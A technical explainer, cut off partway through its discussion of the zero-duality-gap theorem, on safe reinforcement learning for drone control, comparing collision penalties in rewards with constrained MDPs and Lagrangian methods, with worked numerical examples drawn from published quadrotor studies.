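# Safe reinforcement learning with formal constraints for aircraft and drone control

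## How a learned controller flies an aircraft, and what "safe" can mean

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of controllers that learn by trial and error and must also meet a stated safety requirement. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts itself to increase the reward. Controllers trained this way now fly small drones very well. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Delft University of Technology that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It came only third in the race where four drones flew at once, because it had no means of avoiding the others.

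Designers usually try to make a learned controller safe by subtracting reward during training for collisions or for flying too close to an obstacle. They can instead state safety as a constraint, separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does this during training by limiting expected cost. A safety filter does it in flight by checking each command and changing the dangerous ones. Whether either method improves on a reward penalty depends on what the learned component controls and on which of several requirements "safe" refers to.

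### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning treats flying as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

$$(\mathcal S,\ \mathcal A,\ P,\ R,\ \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states the aircraft can be in, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of available commands, called actions. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the aircraft got there.

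Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, define these parts for the Crazyflie, a four-rotor drone that weighs 31.5 grams. The observation contains the position error, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and previous command. Because of sensor and transmission delays, one observation doesn't fully describe the drone's state, so the controller receives the last 32. The task is to hover, and the largest term in the reward is minus 30 times the squared distance from the hover point. The drone also gains 4 points for each step it survives and loses 100 for straying beyond a 0.6 m boundary.

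The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the learned rule that turns the state into a command, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in its neural network. Training looks for the $\theta$ that maximises the expected return, the average over many flights of the discounted sum of rewards:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_0+\gamma\,r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\,\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step of the flight.

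The Crazyflie policy sends 50 commands a second and uses $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward two seconds ahead therefore counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds ahead for less than 1%.

Two training algorithms are common in this field. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs a batch of trials with the current policy and makes the commands that did better than expected more likely. It clips the objective so that an update gains nothing by changing a command's probability by more than a set amount, such as 20%. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience from earlier policies. It maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the commands are, so that the policy keeps exploring. Either can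 train a quadrotor, and *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) applies both to the same two-dimensional flying task. The standard forms of PPO and SAC have no separate measure of danger, so a collision affects training only through the reward.

Both also need a lot of experience, so training usually happens in simulation. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, trained each policy on 50 million interactions. At their rate of 50 commands a second, one real drone would have to fly for more than eleven days, not counting time lost to crashes and repairs. Saj and colleagues run 8,192 simulated drones in parallel. A simulator never matches the real aircraft exactly, and designers try to cover the difference with domain randomisation. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, varied mass and inertia by up to 30% from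 one simulated flight to the next.

### What the policy commands

A quadrotor steers only with its four rotors. Engineers stack its controllers in layers, each of which turns a slower, more abstract command into a faster, more physical one. The simulated drones in *Physics Informed Reconstruction of Four-Dimensional Atmospheric Wind Fields Using Multi-UAS Swarm Observations* (2026) use a typical stack. A position controller with a limit on vertical velocity computes the acceleration the drone needs. Adding gravity to that acceleration gives the direction in which the rotors must push, which determines the roll and pitch angles. An attitude controller computes the torques needed to reach those angles, and a fixed matrix divides torque and thrust among the rotors. Many drones add a loop between attitude and motors that tracks body rates, the speeds of rotation about the drone's own three axes.

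A policy can replace the upper part of this stack or all of it. Kaufmann and colleagues compared policies that command velocity, total thrust with body rates, or the thrust of each rotor. With a perfect model, the two lower-level types tracked about equally well. With a more realistic aerodynamic model and 20 milliseconds of delay, the rotor-level policies crashed on all four of the fastest test paths. The team could not deploy the rotor-level policies on the real drone, which had 60 milliseconds of delay. On a real racing path, the thrust-and-body-rate policies strayed 53 cm on average, compared with 201 cm for the velocity policies.

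Thrust and body rates have since become the usual choice. *SkyDreamer* (2025) notes that most autonomous racing work commands these and leaves the motors to a conventional inner loop. The Delft racer instead runs a small network on the flight controller that sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. *Reinforcement Learning with Inner-loop Dynamics Estimator for Aerial Manipulation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a higher-level policy for a drone with a robot arm, which commands an acceleration, a yaw angle and body rates.

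The layer matters for safety because a velocity command is only a request. In the quadrotor model of Kaufmann and colleagues, velocity changes according to

$$\dot v=\frac{1}{m}\,(\text{rotor thrust}+\text{drag})+g$$

with thrust and drag rotated into the world frame. The rotors set $\dot v$, the acceleration, and velocity follows only as acceleration adds up over time. The thrust has a maximum, and it points along the drone's own vertical axis, so braking sideways means tilting first. The motors lag too: in the Crazyflie model they cover about 63% of a change in speed in 0.03 seconds. A method that treats "set velocity to zero" as if it took effect at once is reasoning about a vehicle that does not exist.

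### Four requirements under one word

Let $\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of states that satisfy the safety requirement, such as those at least half a metre from any obstacle, and let the cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$ record unsafe behaviour separately from the reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to build a constraint from quantities like these. Three of the four meanings of "safe" that matter most for aircraft come from that list, with slightly adapted notation.

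The mildest is a bound on expected total cost, with budget $d$ and a discount factor $\gamma_c$ for the cost:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

A chance constraint limits the probability $\delta$ that anything goes wrong at any point in the flight:

$$\mathbb P_\pi\left[\,s_t\notin\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for some } t\le T\,\right]\le\delta$$

Every-step safety asks for no violation at all, with probability one:

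$$\mathbb P_\pi\left[\,s_t\in\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}\,\right]=1\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

Worst-case safety drops probabilities altogether. The next state is $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,w_t)$, where $w_t$ is a disturbance such as wind, and the designer names a set $W$ of permitted disturbances:

$$s_t\in\mathcal S_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{for all } t\le T\ \text{and every sequence with } w_t\in W$$

A policy can be safe under one of these definitions and unsafe under another. Suppose each flight lasts 500 steps, every step inside the half-metre margin has a cost of 1 with no discounting, and the budget is an average cost of 5 per flight. Policy A spends five steps inside the margin on every flight. Policy B stays out of the margin on 19 flights out of 20 and spends 100 steps inside it on the other, which is two seconds at 50 commands a second. Both average a cost of 5, so both meet the budget,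 but neither has every-step safety. Only B meets a chance constraint that allows violations on up to 5% of flights, because A violates the margin on every flight.

Limiting an average or a total works well for some quantities. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay within its battery's capacity. Limiting an average is less suitable for collisions, because later safe flights don't undo a crash.

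A limit on the average still gives a limit on the probability, because the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to link the two formulations. A budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per flight therefore guarantees that the chance of violation is at most 5%. The budget is stricter than necessary, since policy B exceeds it a hundredfold even though its violation probability is exactly 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same result with a slightly different cost and states that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

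Discounting weakens the link between the cost budget and the probability of safety. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, an unsafe step at the end of a ten-second flight counts for less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, so a policy could meet a discounted budget by crashing late. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds how far discounting can shift that probability by a term of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, and shows that a tighter threshold removes the shift.

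These gaps all disappear if the budget is zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero on practically every flight. But a zero budget may not be achievable. If a simulator draws gusts from a bell curve, a gust can be strong enough to push any drone into the wall, so strict every-step safety is impossible. Somebody has to decide which gusts are too strong to count. Worst-case safety makes that decision explicit by specifying a set $W$ of winds, and the guarantee holds only while the wind stays in $W$. Stricter requirements also tend to reduce performance. Wachi and colleagues observe that policies under probability-one constraints usually earn less reward.

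### Not having crashed yet

A drone 1 m from a wall and closing at 5 m/s has not collided. If the requirement is simply "no contact", the drone is in the safe set. To stay there it must stop within the metre, which takes a constant deceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{2d}=\frac{5^2}{2\times 1}=12.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

where $d$ is now the distance to the wall. If the drone can brake at only 10 m/s², and the wall is too wide to dodge, the collision is already certain.

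This is why the methods in this field need a second, smaller set. A control-invariant set $\mathcal C$ is a part of the safe set within which some available command can always keep the aircraft:

$$\mathcal C\subseteq\mathcal S_{\text{safe}},\qquad \text{for every } s\in\mathcal C \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } f(s,a,w)\in\mathcal C \text{ for all } w\in W$$

From any state in $\mathcal C$, some command leads to another state in $\mathcal C$, where such a command exists again, so the aircraft can remain in $\mathcal C$ indefinitely. Membership of the safe set concerns only the present moment, and can often be checked from an immediate cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022), for example, approximates the safe set from inside by the states whose immediate cost is under a threshold. Finding a control-invariant set, by contrast, requires a model of how the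 aircraft moves.

The Crazyflie figures show how much that model matters. Four rotors at 0.148 newtons each can accelerate 31.5 grams at 18.8 m/s². Holding height takes 9.8 m/s² of vertical acceleration, which, by Pythagoras, leaves about 16 m/s² for braking. That exceeds the 12.5 m/s² needed to stop in time, but the drone reaches it only after tilting back by 58 degrees. Suppose it starts level, at full thrust, and pitches at 11.6 rad/s, the highest body rate in Kaufmann and colleagues' test paths (flown by a much heavier drone). The tilt takes 88 milliseconds and uses 0.42 m of the available metre, and the drone stops after 0.97 m. A delay of one control period, 20 milliseconds, adds 0.1 m, so the drone hits the wall. This rough calculation ignores drag, which would increase the margin, and motor lag and the drone's width, which would reduce it. A simpler model, in which the drone brakes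 at 16 m/s² immediately, would have put this state inside the control-invariant set.

### Safe when, and on what evidence

A safety requirement can apply while the policy is still learning, or only to the finished policy. Wachi and colleagues record which applies to each algorithm they survey. Algorithms that limit cumulative cost mostly aim for safety after training has converged, and several of the best known, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), have no proven safety guarantee during or after training. Algorithms that offer safety guarantees during learning typically constrain every individual step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses safety during learning and lists planetary exploration and healthcare as applications. Safety during learning matters less for a drone trained in simulation, where a crash only wastes computing time, but it matters fully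 if the policy keeps learning aboard the real aircraft.

Safety claims also differ in their evidence, which may be a theorem that covers every flight meeting its assumptions or a collision rate measured on a limited set of flights. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) presents a racing policy with no theorem behind it, and suggests that safety among other drones comes from training against varied opponents rather than from isolated constraints. The policy finished all 13 of its solo time trials on a real track, and in 64,000 simulated four-drone races it completed more of the course than any rival method. But 13 successes in 13 independent attempts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 20%. Performance also depends on the test conditions. When copies of the policy raced each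 other in simulation, the average share of the race completed before a crash fell from roughly 90% with four drones to 56% with eight.

Simulation can supply the numbers that real flights cannot, if the simulator fails in the same ways as the aircraft. The Delft team's most reliable network succeeded in 88.4% of 43 real flights, close to the roughly 90% that the networks reached in simulation. But Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated crash rates were a poor guide to real ones across their networks. The simulator did not accurately model the errors the drone made when estimating its own position from camera images, and those errors caused some of the real crashes. A proof that assumes the controller knows the drone's true position also leaves out these errors.

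## Collision avoidance by reward penalty, and where it falls short

The simplest reward penalty is a fixed charge when a flight ends in a crash. Hong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *CMRL*, use one for a drone that navigates by depth camera among obstacles from 1 cm to 5 m across:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{on reaching the goal}\\ -10 & \text{on a collision}\\ -10 & \text{on leaving the permitted region}\\ r_{\text{prog}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

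The term $r_{\text{prog}}$ sums small penalties for distance from the goal, excess speed, rotation, and flying sideways or backwards. The distance penalty is 0.01 times the logarithm of the horizontal distance, which is 0.03 points per step at 20 m from the goal if the logarithm is natural. The policy issues ten commands a second, so the crash penalty equals about 33 seconds of waiting at that distance. The crash penalty is essential in this design because nearly every step is penalized and arrival earns no reward, so an immediate crash would otherwise score better than flying to the goal.

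### Charging for closeness and speed

A crash penalty arrives only when it is too late to do anything, so many designers add a term that grows as the drone nears an obstacle. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, a system for training quadrotor policies and moving them onto real drones, collect the usual forms. One is an inverse-distance penalty:

$$r^{\text{avoid}}=-\lambda\,\frac{1}{d+b}$$

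Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reward closeness, but its text makes clear that the term is a penalty.)

Another form scales the penalty by the approach speed $v_c$:

$$r^{\text{avoid}}=-v_c\,\max\big(1-(d-r_q),\,0\big)^2$$

where $r_q$ is the drone's radius, so $d-r_q$ is the clearance. Sun and colleagues add a further term that varies smoothly with clearance. With 0.4 m to spare, the part shown charges 1.8 points at 5 m/s and 0.36 at 1 m/s. A drone that hovers beside a wall pays nothing.

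The penalty starts at one metre of clearance, which is late for a fast drone. Stopping from 10 m/s within a metre takes 50 m/s² of deceleration. The lighter of the two E2E-Fly drones weighs 0.47 kg without its battery and has four motors of 5.12 newtons each, so even with all its thrust pointing backwards it could decelerate at only about 44 m/s². At that speed, the policy has to brake before the penalty begins. It can learn to do so because training also uses a value estimate, a prediction of the total reward still to come, but its safety then depends on that prediction being right.

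Tadevosyan, Osipenko and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwarm*, train small drones to land among obstacles. They combine a constant collision penalty with a term that, slightly simplified, is

$$r^{\text{velocity}}=-k\,\|v\|^2\left(\frac{1}{d_{\text{obs}}^2+\epsilon}+\frac{1}{d_{\text{pad}}^2+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{obs}}$ and $d_{\text{pad}}$ are the distances to the nearest obstacle and landing pad, $k$ is an adjustable weight and $\epsilon$ again prevents division by zero. For a drone flying straight at an obstacle, $d_{\text{obs}}/\|v\|$ is the time left before contact, so the obstacle part grows with the inverse square of that time. But the formula uses total speed, so it charges a drone just as much for flying away from an obstacle as for flying towards it.

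The resulting drones are slower. In simulation with a stationary pad, they took 17 seconds to land, compared with 12 for an earlier method called MARLander. They succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 92% for MARLander, but Tadevosyan and colleagues report 30 simulated runs, so the difference is about one landing. On a real drone, four of five flights succeeded.

Adding a distance term to the reward does not always make the best policy more cautious. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole flight, these terms cancel to leave an amount that depends only on the starting state (if $\Phi$ is zero at the end), so shaping can speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best. *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*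 (2026) combines such shaping with a fixed collision penalty, $-k_C$. Any net penalty for collisions in the reward therefore has to come from $k_C$ and the other base rewards.

### What the weights imply

These terms are easy to weight badly. For racing among obstacles, Sun and colleagues give 0.9 points per metre of progress and 5 for reaching a target, subtract 4 for a crash, and weight the inverse-distance penalty by 0.01. The crash penalty is therefore smaller than the reward for one target and about equal to the reward for 4.4 metres of progress. At 10 m/s and 30 commands a second, the drone earns 0.3 points for progress at each step. The inverse-distance penalty reaches 0.3 only about 3 cm from an obstacle, and the drone's arms are 7.5 cm long, so by then it has already crashed. The penalty can affect which of two equally fast routes the drone takes, but it will hardly ever make the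 drone give up speed.

These weights don't look especially cautious, but the policy had a 100% success rate on all three simulated test tracks and reached more than 10 m/s.

Mistakes in the formula itself are also possible. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, train a drone to keep clear of other air traffic. They print the penalty for entering an obstacle's protected zone as

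$$R_{\text{col}}=-\frac{\|P-P_{\text{obs}}\|}{\mathfrak R_{\text{obs}}}$$

where $P$ is the drone's position, $P_{\text{obs}}$ the centre of the obstacle and $\mathfrak R_{\text{obs}}$ the radius of the zone. This gives $-1$ at the edge and zero at the centre, so a drone already inside the zone would improve its score by flying further in. It may well be a misprint that the code doesn't share. Still, a reward of this kind produces no error message, and the headline results might not expose it either. Panda and colleagues count a mission as successful if the drone reaches its destination within 500 steps, and they warn against reading that figure as a measure of collision safety.

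### A price on crashing, and the risk it permits

Even a correctly written penalty only puts a price on crashing. Suppose a drone can take a shortcut that earns 12 points or a detour that earns 10. The detour is perfectly safe. The shortcut ends in a crash with probability $p$, and a crash ends the flight, earns nothing and costs a penalty $P$. The expected return of the shortcut is

$$12(1-p)-pP$$

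which exceeds 10 whenever

$$p<\frac{2}{12+P}$$

With $P=100$ the threshold is 1.8%, so a policy that maximises expected return will take the shortcut at a crash risk of 1.7%, or roughly one flight in 60. This can happen even when training works correctly, because the designer specified this trade in the reward, probably without knowing it.

The permitted risk also changes when the rewards do. If the shortcut earns $R_s$ and the detour $R_d$, the threshold becomes

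$$p^*=\frac{R_s-R_d}{R_s+P}$$

If the operator raises the shortcut's reward from 12 to 20 and leaves the penalty at 100, the acceptable crash probability rises from 1.8% to 8.3%. To keep it at 1.8%, the designer has to recalculate $P$ every time any other reward changes, and there is no simple formula for this in a real task with thousands of possible routes. A constraint such as "at most 1.8% of flights may crash" stays the same when rewards change.

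### Why the penalty can't just be enormous

A large enough $P$ would rule out the shortcut. To do so at every risk above one in a million, the penalty has to be almost exactly 2 million points, while a good flight earns 12 points.

The first difficulty is that a beginner will learn not to fly. If staying on the ground scores zero, trying the shortcut pays only when

$$p<\frac{12}{12+P}$$

With a crash penalty of $P=100$, flying is worthwhile only if the crash risk is below 10.7%, which a half-trained policy might achieve. Raising $P$ to 2 million lowers that threshold to 6 in a million. An untrained policy crashes far more often than that, so flying looks like a bad choice early in training.

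The penalty also degrades the value estimate, which now has to cover a range from 12 down to minus 2 million. An error of one millionth of that range is as large as the 2-point difference between the shortcut and the detour. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks that difference along with the penalty.

Later in training the problem reverses, because crashes become too rare to learn from. A training run of 50 million interactions, the length used in the 2022 benchmark comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, would make 100,000 flights of 500 steps. Suppose the shortcut has a true crash risk of one in 100,000, ten times the intended limit. Even if every flight took the shortcut, there would be a 37% chance of no crash at all, in which case the learner would never receive the penalty and the size of $P$ would make no difference.

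Designers can reduce some of these problems. Sun and colleagues train in stages, first with no obstacles, then with a few, then with many, so that the policy can already fly before obstacles are added. A penalty for near misses also helps, since near misses are much more common than crashes. But the designer must then also choose how large that penalty should be relative to the penalty for a crash.

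### How discounting shrinks a distant crash

Discounting reduces the penalty further. The discount factor applies at every step, so its effect over a given time depends on how often the policy acts. At 100 steps a second with $\gamma=0.99$, a crash five seconds ahead is 500 steps away, and

$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066$$

A nominal crash penalty of 100 counts for only 0.66, or about 0.7%, when the policy makes the decision that leads to the crash. An immediate reward of one point therefore outweighs it.

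Published settings vary a lot in this respect. Sun and colleagues use the same $\gamma$ of 0.99 but only 30 commands a second, so a crash five seconds ahead keeps 22% of its weight. The *SkyDreamer* racing policy acts 90 times a second with $\gamma=0.997$, so the same crash keeps 26%. Copying 0.99 from a slow controller to a fast one would make the drone discount future crashes much more heavily, even if the rewards stayed the same.

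The effect of discounting depends on the time between a decision and its consequences. Discounting hardly affects a choice between two routes if the reward and the crash both come at the end, because it shrinks them equally. It does harm when the reward comes first, as when a drone gains time by speeding into a passage that turns out to be blocked. A small drone among trees often has a second or two between mistake and impact. Two aircraft on converging courses may have much longer, so a penalty discounted at every step of a fast control loop would suit them poorly.

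### Racing without a crash penalty

The SkyDreamer team removed the penalty altogether. An earlier racing controller from the same field had charged for hitting a gate. In the SkyDreamer experiments such penalties hindered learning and gave no benefit over simply ending the flight at the collision. The team's reward is

$$r_t=5\,r_{\text{prog}}-r_{\text{rate}}+30\,r_{\text{gate}}$$

where $r_{\text{prog}}$ is the number of metres gained towards the next gate, $r_{\text{rate}}$ discourages very fast rotation, and $r_{\text{gate}}$ falls from 1 at the centre of a gate to 0 at its edge.

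A drone still loses a lot of reward by crashing under this scheme, because it earns nothing afterwards. At a steady 10 m/s, progress alone earns about 0.56 points a step, and with $\gamma=0.997$ the discounted sum of all future progress is about 185 points. A crash forfeits this sum, which is six times the largest reward for passing a gate. With the E2E-Fly racing weights, the same calculation gives about 30 points of lost progress, compared with an explicit crash penalty of 4. In the shortcut example, the 12 in the denominator represents the reward lost by crashing, so even with $P=0$ the drone avoids the shortcut when its crash risk exceeds one in six.

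Two other parts of the SkyDreamer design discourage risky flying without a penalty. The gate reward encourages the drone to keep away from the frame. The simulator also ends the flight if the drone is less than half a metre up and either descending faster than 1 m/s or tilted by more than 60 degrees, even if it hasn't touched anything. The policy learned to climb before accelerating forwards.

This result doesn't carry over to every task. Ending a flight early forfeits future reward in racing, where rewards are mostly positive, but would avoid further negative reward in CMRL, where they are mostly negative. Sun and colleagues also found terminal rewards important when they trained with PPO, but their comparison removed the goal bonus and the crash penalty together, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. The SkyDreamer team's experience does show that a larger explicit penalty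 isn't automatically safer, even in a task where every collision ends the run.

### The case for penalties

Penalties are still used despite these problems because they take only a few lines of code and work with any standard training algorithm. The policy learns from what happens in the simulator, so the method doesn't need equations for the aircraft's motion, although someone still has to build the simulator. Penalties also add no computation in flight, because the drone doesn't calculate its reward after training. Tadevosyan and colleagues point out that some safety layers need more computing power than a small drone can carry. ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system for airliners, also came from an optimisation that weighed collisions against other undesirable outcomes.

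Safety sometimes depends more on what a policy can detect and remember than on the collision penalty. Hong and colleagues trained four policies with the same reward, including a 10-point penalty for collisions. The simplest succeeded on only 12% of simulated flights among obstacles of mixed sizes, while the full CMRL version reached 81%. The full version had an image encoder that accounts for the width of the drone's body and a memory covering the last second, which made it better at detecting thin poles and remembering what lay behind large obstacles. A constraint on collisions would have done little to help a policy that couldn't detect the poles.

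But 81% is still far from safe. The full policy failed on between 9% and 23% of its flights across the six test environments, and the real flights, in a forest at about 1.4 m/s, provide only qualitative evidence. Better perception lowered the failure rate but set no upper bound on it.

### Reasons given for moving to formal constraints

The most direct argument for abandoning penalties comes from work on cars. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) calls reward shaping alone insufficient because it "lacks formal safety guarantees", and restates the problem as a CMDP. The criticism is fair, but switching to a CMDP does not fully answer it, because a CMDP enforces its constraints only on average and several of the best-known CMDP algorithms have no proof of safety.

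*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that uses drones as a running example, gives more practical reasons why a penalty may not prevent collisions. A policy may still choose a collision with a penalty of 100 if the expected reward elsewhere is high enough, if the penalty is badly scaled against the other rewards, or if the value estimate is wrong in unfamiliar states. Bista then turns to constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which keep cost separate from reward. This deals well with the first two problems because nobody has to express a crash in units of reward. It helps much less with the third, because a cost estimate can be wrong in an unfamiliar state for the same reasons as a value estimate.

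Tadevosyan and colleagues are concerned instead that ordinary reinforcement learning has no built-in way to keep a system safe while it explores. They combine their penalties with what they call a control barrier net, but the paper doesn't give the net's equations. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise keeps penalties alongside its shield. Its reward has separate terms for safety and for collisions, with weights tuned by experiment to balance safety, agility and task completion.

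Other drone researchers who train with penalties plan next steps other than formal constraints. Sun and colleagues complain that reward design relies on heuristic tuning and expert knowledge, but they respond with better guidance on writing rewards, and they expect progress to come from combining reinforcement learning with simulators that supply exact gradients. Hong and colleagues plan to add moving obstacles and more complex surroundings. Even Tadevosyan and colleagues list moving obstacles and attention models as future work, not stronger guarantees. Formal constraints are therefore one of several next steps, and the field doesn't treat them as the obvious choice.

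On the real aircraft, the E2E-Fly control software can switch from the learned policy to a stabilised hover, either when a pilot orders it or automatically when it detects a hazard. By adding this simple backup to a policy trained with penalties, the team tacitly admitted that the penalties weren't enough on their own. A penalty shapes the policy only during training, so any check on an individual command in flight has to come from something else on board.

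Replacing the penalty with a constraint wouldn't provide that check either, and it wouldn't supply the missing crashes. If a learner has never crashed on the shortcut, its recorded crash rate there is zero, and it will appear to meet a limit of one crash in a million flights. A constraint does let the designer state the acceptable risk directly instead of choosing a penalty size, though training then has to find the penalty that achieves that risk. Experiments would have to show whether this works better in practice than a carefully tuned penalty.

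## Constrained Markov decision processes: safety as a budget on expected cost

A CMDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$ to the ordinary decision problem. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

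A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget. In *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) give the example of autonomous wingmen that should keep up with a lead aircraft, stay safely separated and save fuel. A single reward needs a weight for each of these aims, whereas a CMDP can reward keeping up and set separate limits on loss of separation and fuel use.

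The earlier choice between a shortcut worth 12 points and a detour worth 10 illustrates the effect of a budget. A flight that crashes still earns nothing, but this time there is no added penalty. The shortcut ends in a crash on 2% of flights and the detour never does. A crash has a cost of 1, so the expected cost of a flight is its crash probability. The operator sets the budget at $d=0.005$, or one crash in 200 flights.

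The shortcut earns $0.98\times 12=11.76$ points on average, compared with 10 for the detour. A policy that always takes the shortcut uses four times the budget, while one that always takes the detour uses none of it.

### A linear programme over state-action frequencies

When the states and actions are few enough to list, and the designer knows the transition rule, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the aircraft takes each action in each state, which together form the occupancy measure:

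$$x(s,a)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

Return and cost are both linear in these numbers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

The designer can't pick the frequencies freely, because an aircraft can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, every state must satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')$$

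The programme maximises $J$ subject to this flow condition, the budget and $x\ge 0$. Dividing each $x(s,a)$ by $\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$, the total for state $s$, gives the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in that state.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that the frequencies sum to one, but they print the budget as $d$ when it should be $(1-\gamma)d$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the programme as printed would allow 100 times the intended cost.

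The route example has a single decision, so the only unknowns are the shares of flights that take the shortcut and the detour:

$$\max\ 11.76\,x_S+10\,x_D\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_S+x_D=1,\quad 0.02\,x_S\le 0.005$$

The solution is $x_S=0.25$, so the best policy takes the shortcut on a randomly chosen quarter of flights. It crashes on exactly 0.5% of all flights and earns 10.44 points on average.

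The randomness comes from the geometry of the linear programme, which always has an optimum at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Without a budget, the corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The budget cuts off some of these corners and creates new ones partway along the edges, where two deterministic policies mix. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomised policies in connection with several constraints, but the route example needs one even with a single constraint. With one budget, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, as counting the nonzero frequencies at a corner shows.

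Linear programming is impractical for a real drone. Twelve numbers describe the position, orientation and motion of a rigid quadrotor, and allowing each just ten values gives a trillion states. Reinforcement learning therefore uses a different method to search for the same optimum.

### Turning the budget into a price

Suppose the designer charges the policy $\lambda\ge 0$ for every unit of cost above the budget and refunds the same amount for every unit below it. The result is the Lagrangian, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier:

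$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

If a policy is within budget, the lowest value that any $\lambda$ can give it is $J(\pi)$, at $\lambda=0$. If it is over budget, a large enough $\lambda$ pushes its value as low as one likes. The policy with the best worst case over $\lambda$ is therefore the solution of the constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)$$

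Lagrangian methods solve this with the order reversed. For each $\lambda$ they find the best policy, and then they look for the $\lambda$ that makes the resulting value smallest:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ g(\lambda),\qquad g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\ \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)$$

This is the dual problem. The reversal helps because, with $\lambda$ fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. In other words, it is a reward penalty. The slope of $g$ is $d-J_c$, so moving downhill on $g$ gives the update

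$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price, which goes up when the policy is over budget and down when it is under.

In the route example,

$$g(\lambda)=\max\big(11.76-0.015\,\lambda,\ \ 10+0.005\,\lambda\big)$$

where the first expression comes from always taking the shortcut and the second from always taking the detour. The two lines cross at $\lambda=88$, where both equal 10.44, the same value that the linear programme gave.

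### What the zero-duality-gap theorem proves

Reversing the order of the maximum and minimum can change the optimal value, and the difference is the duality gap. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that a CMDP has no gap if its rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition).

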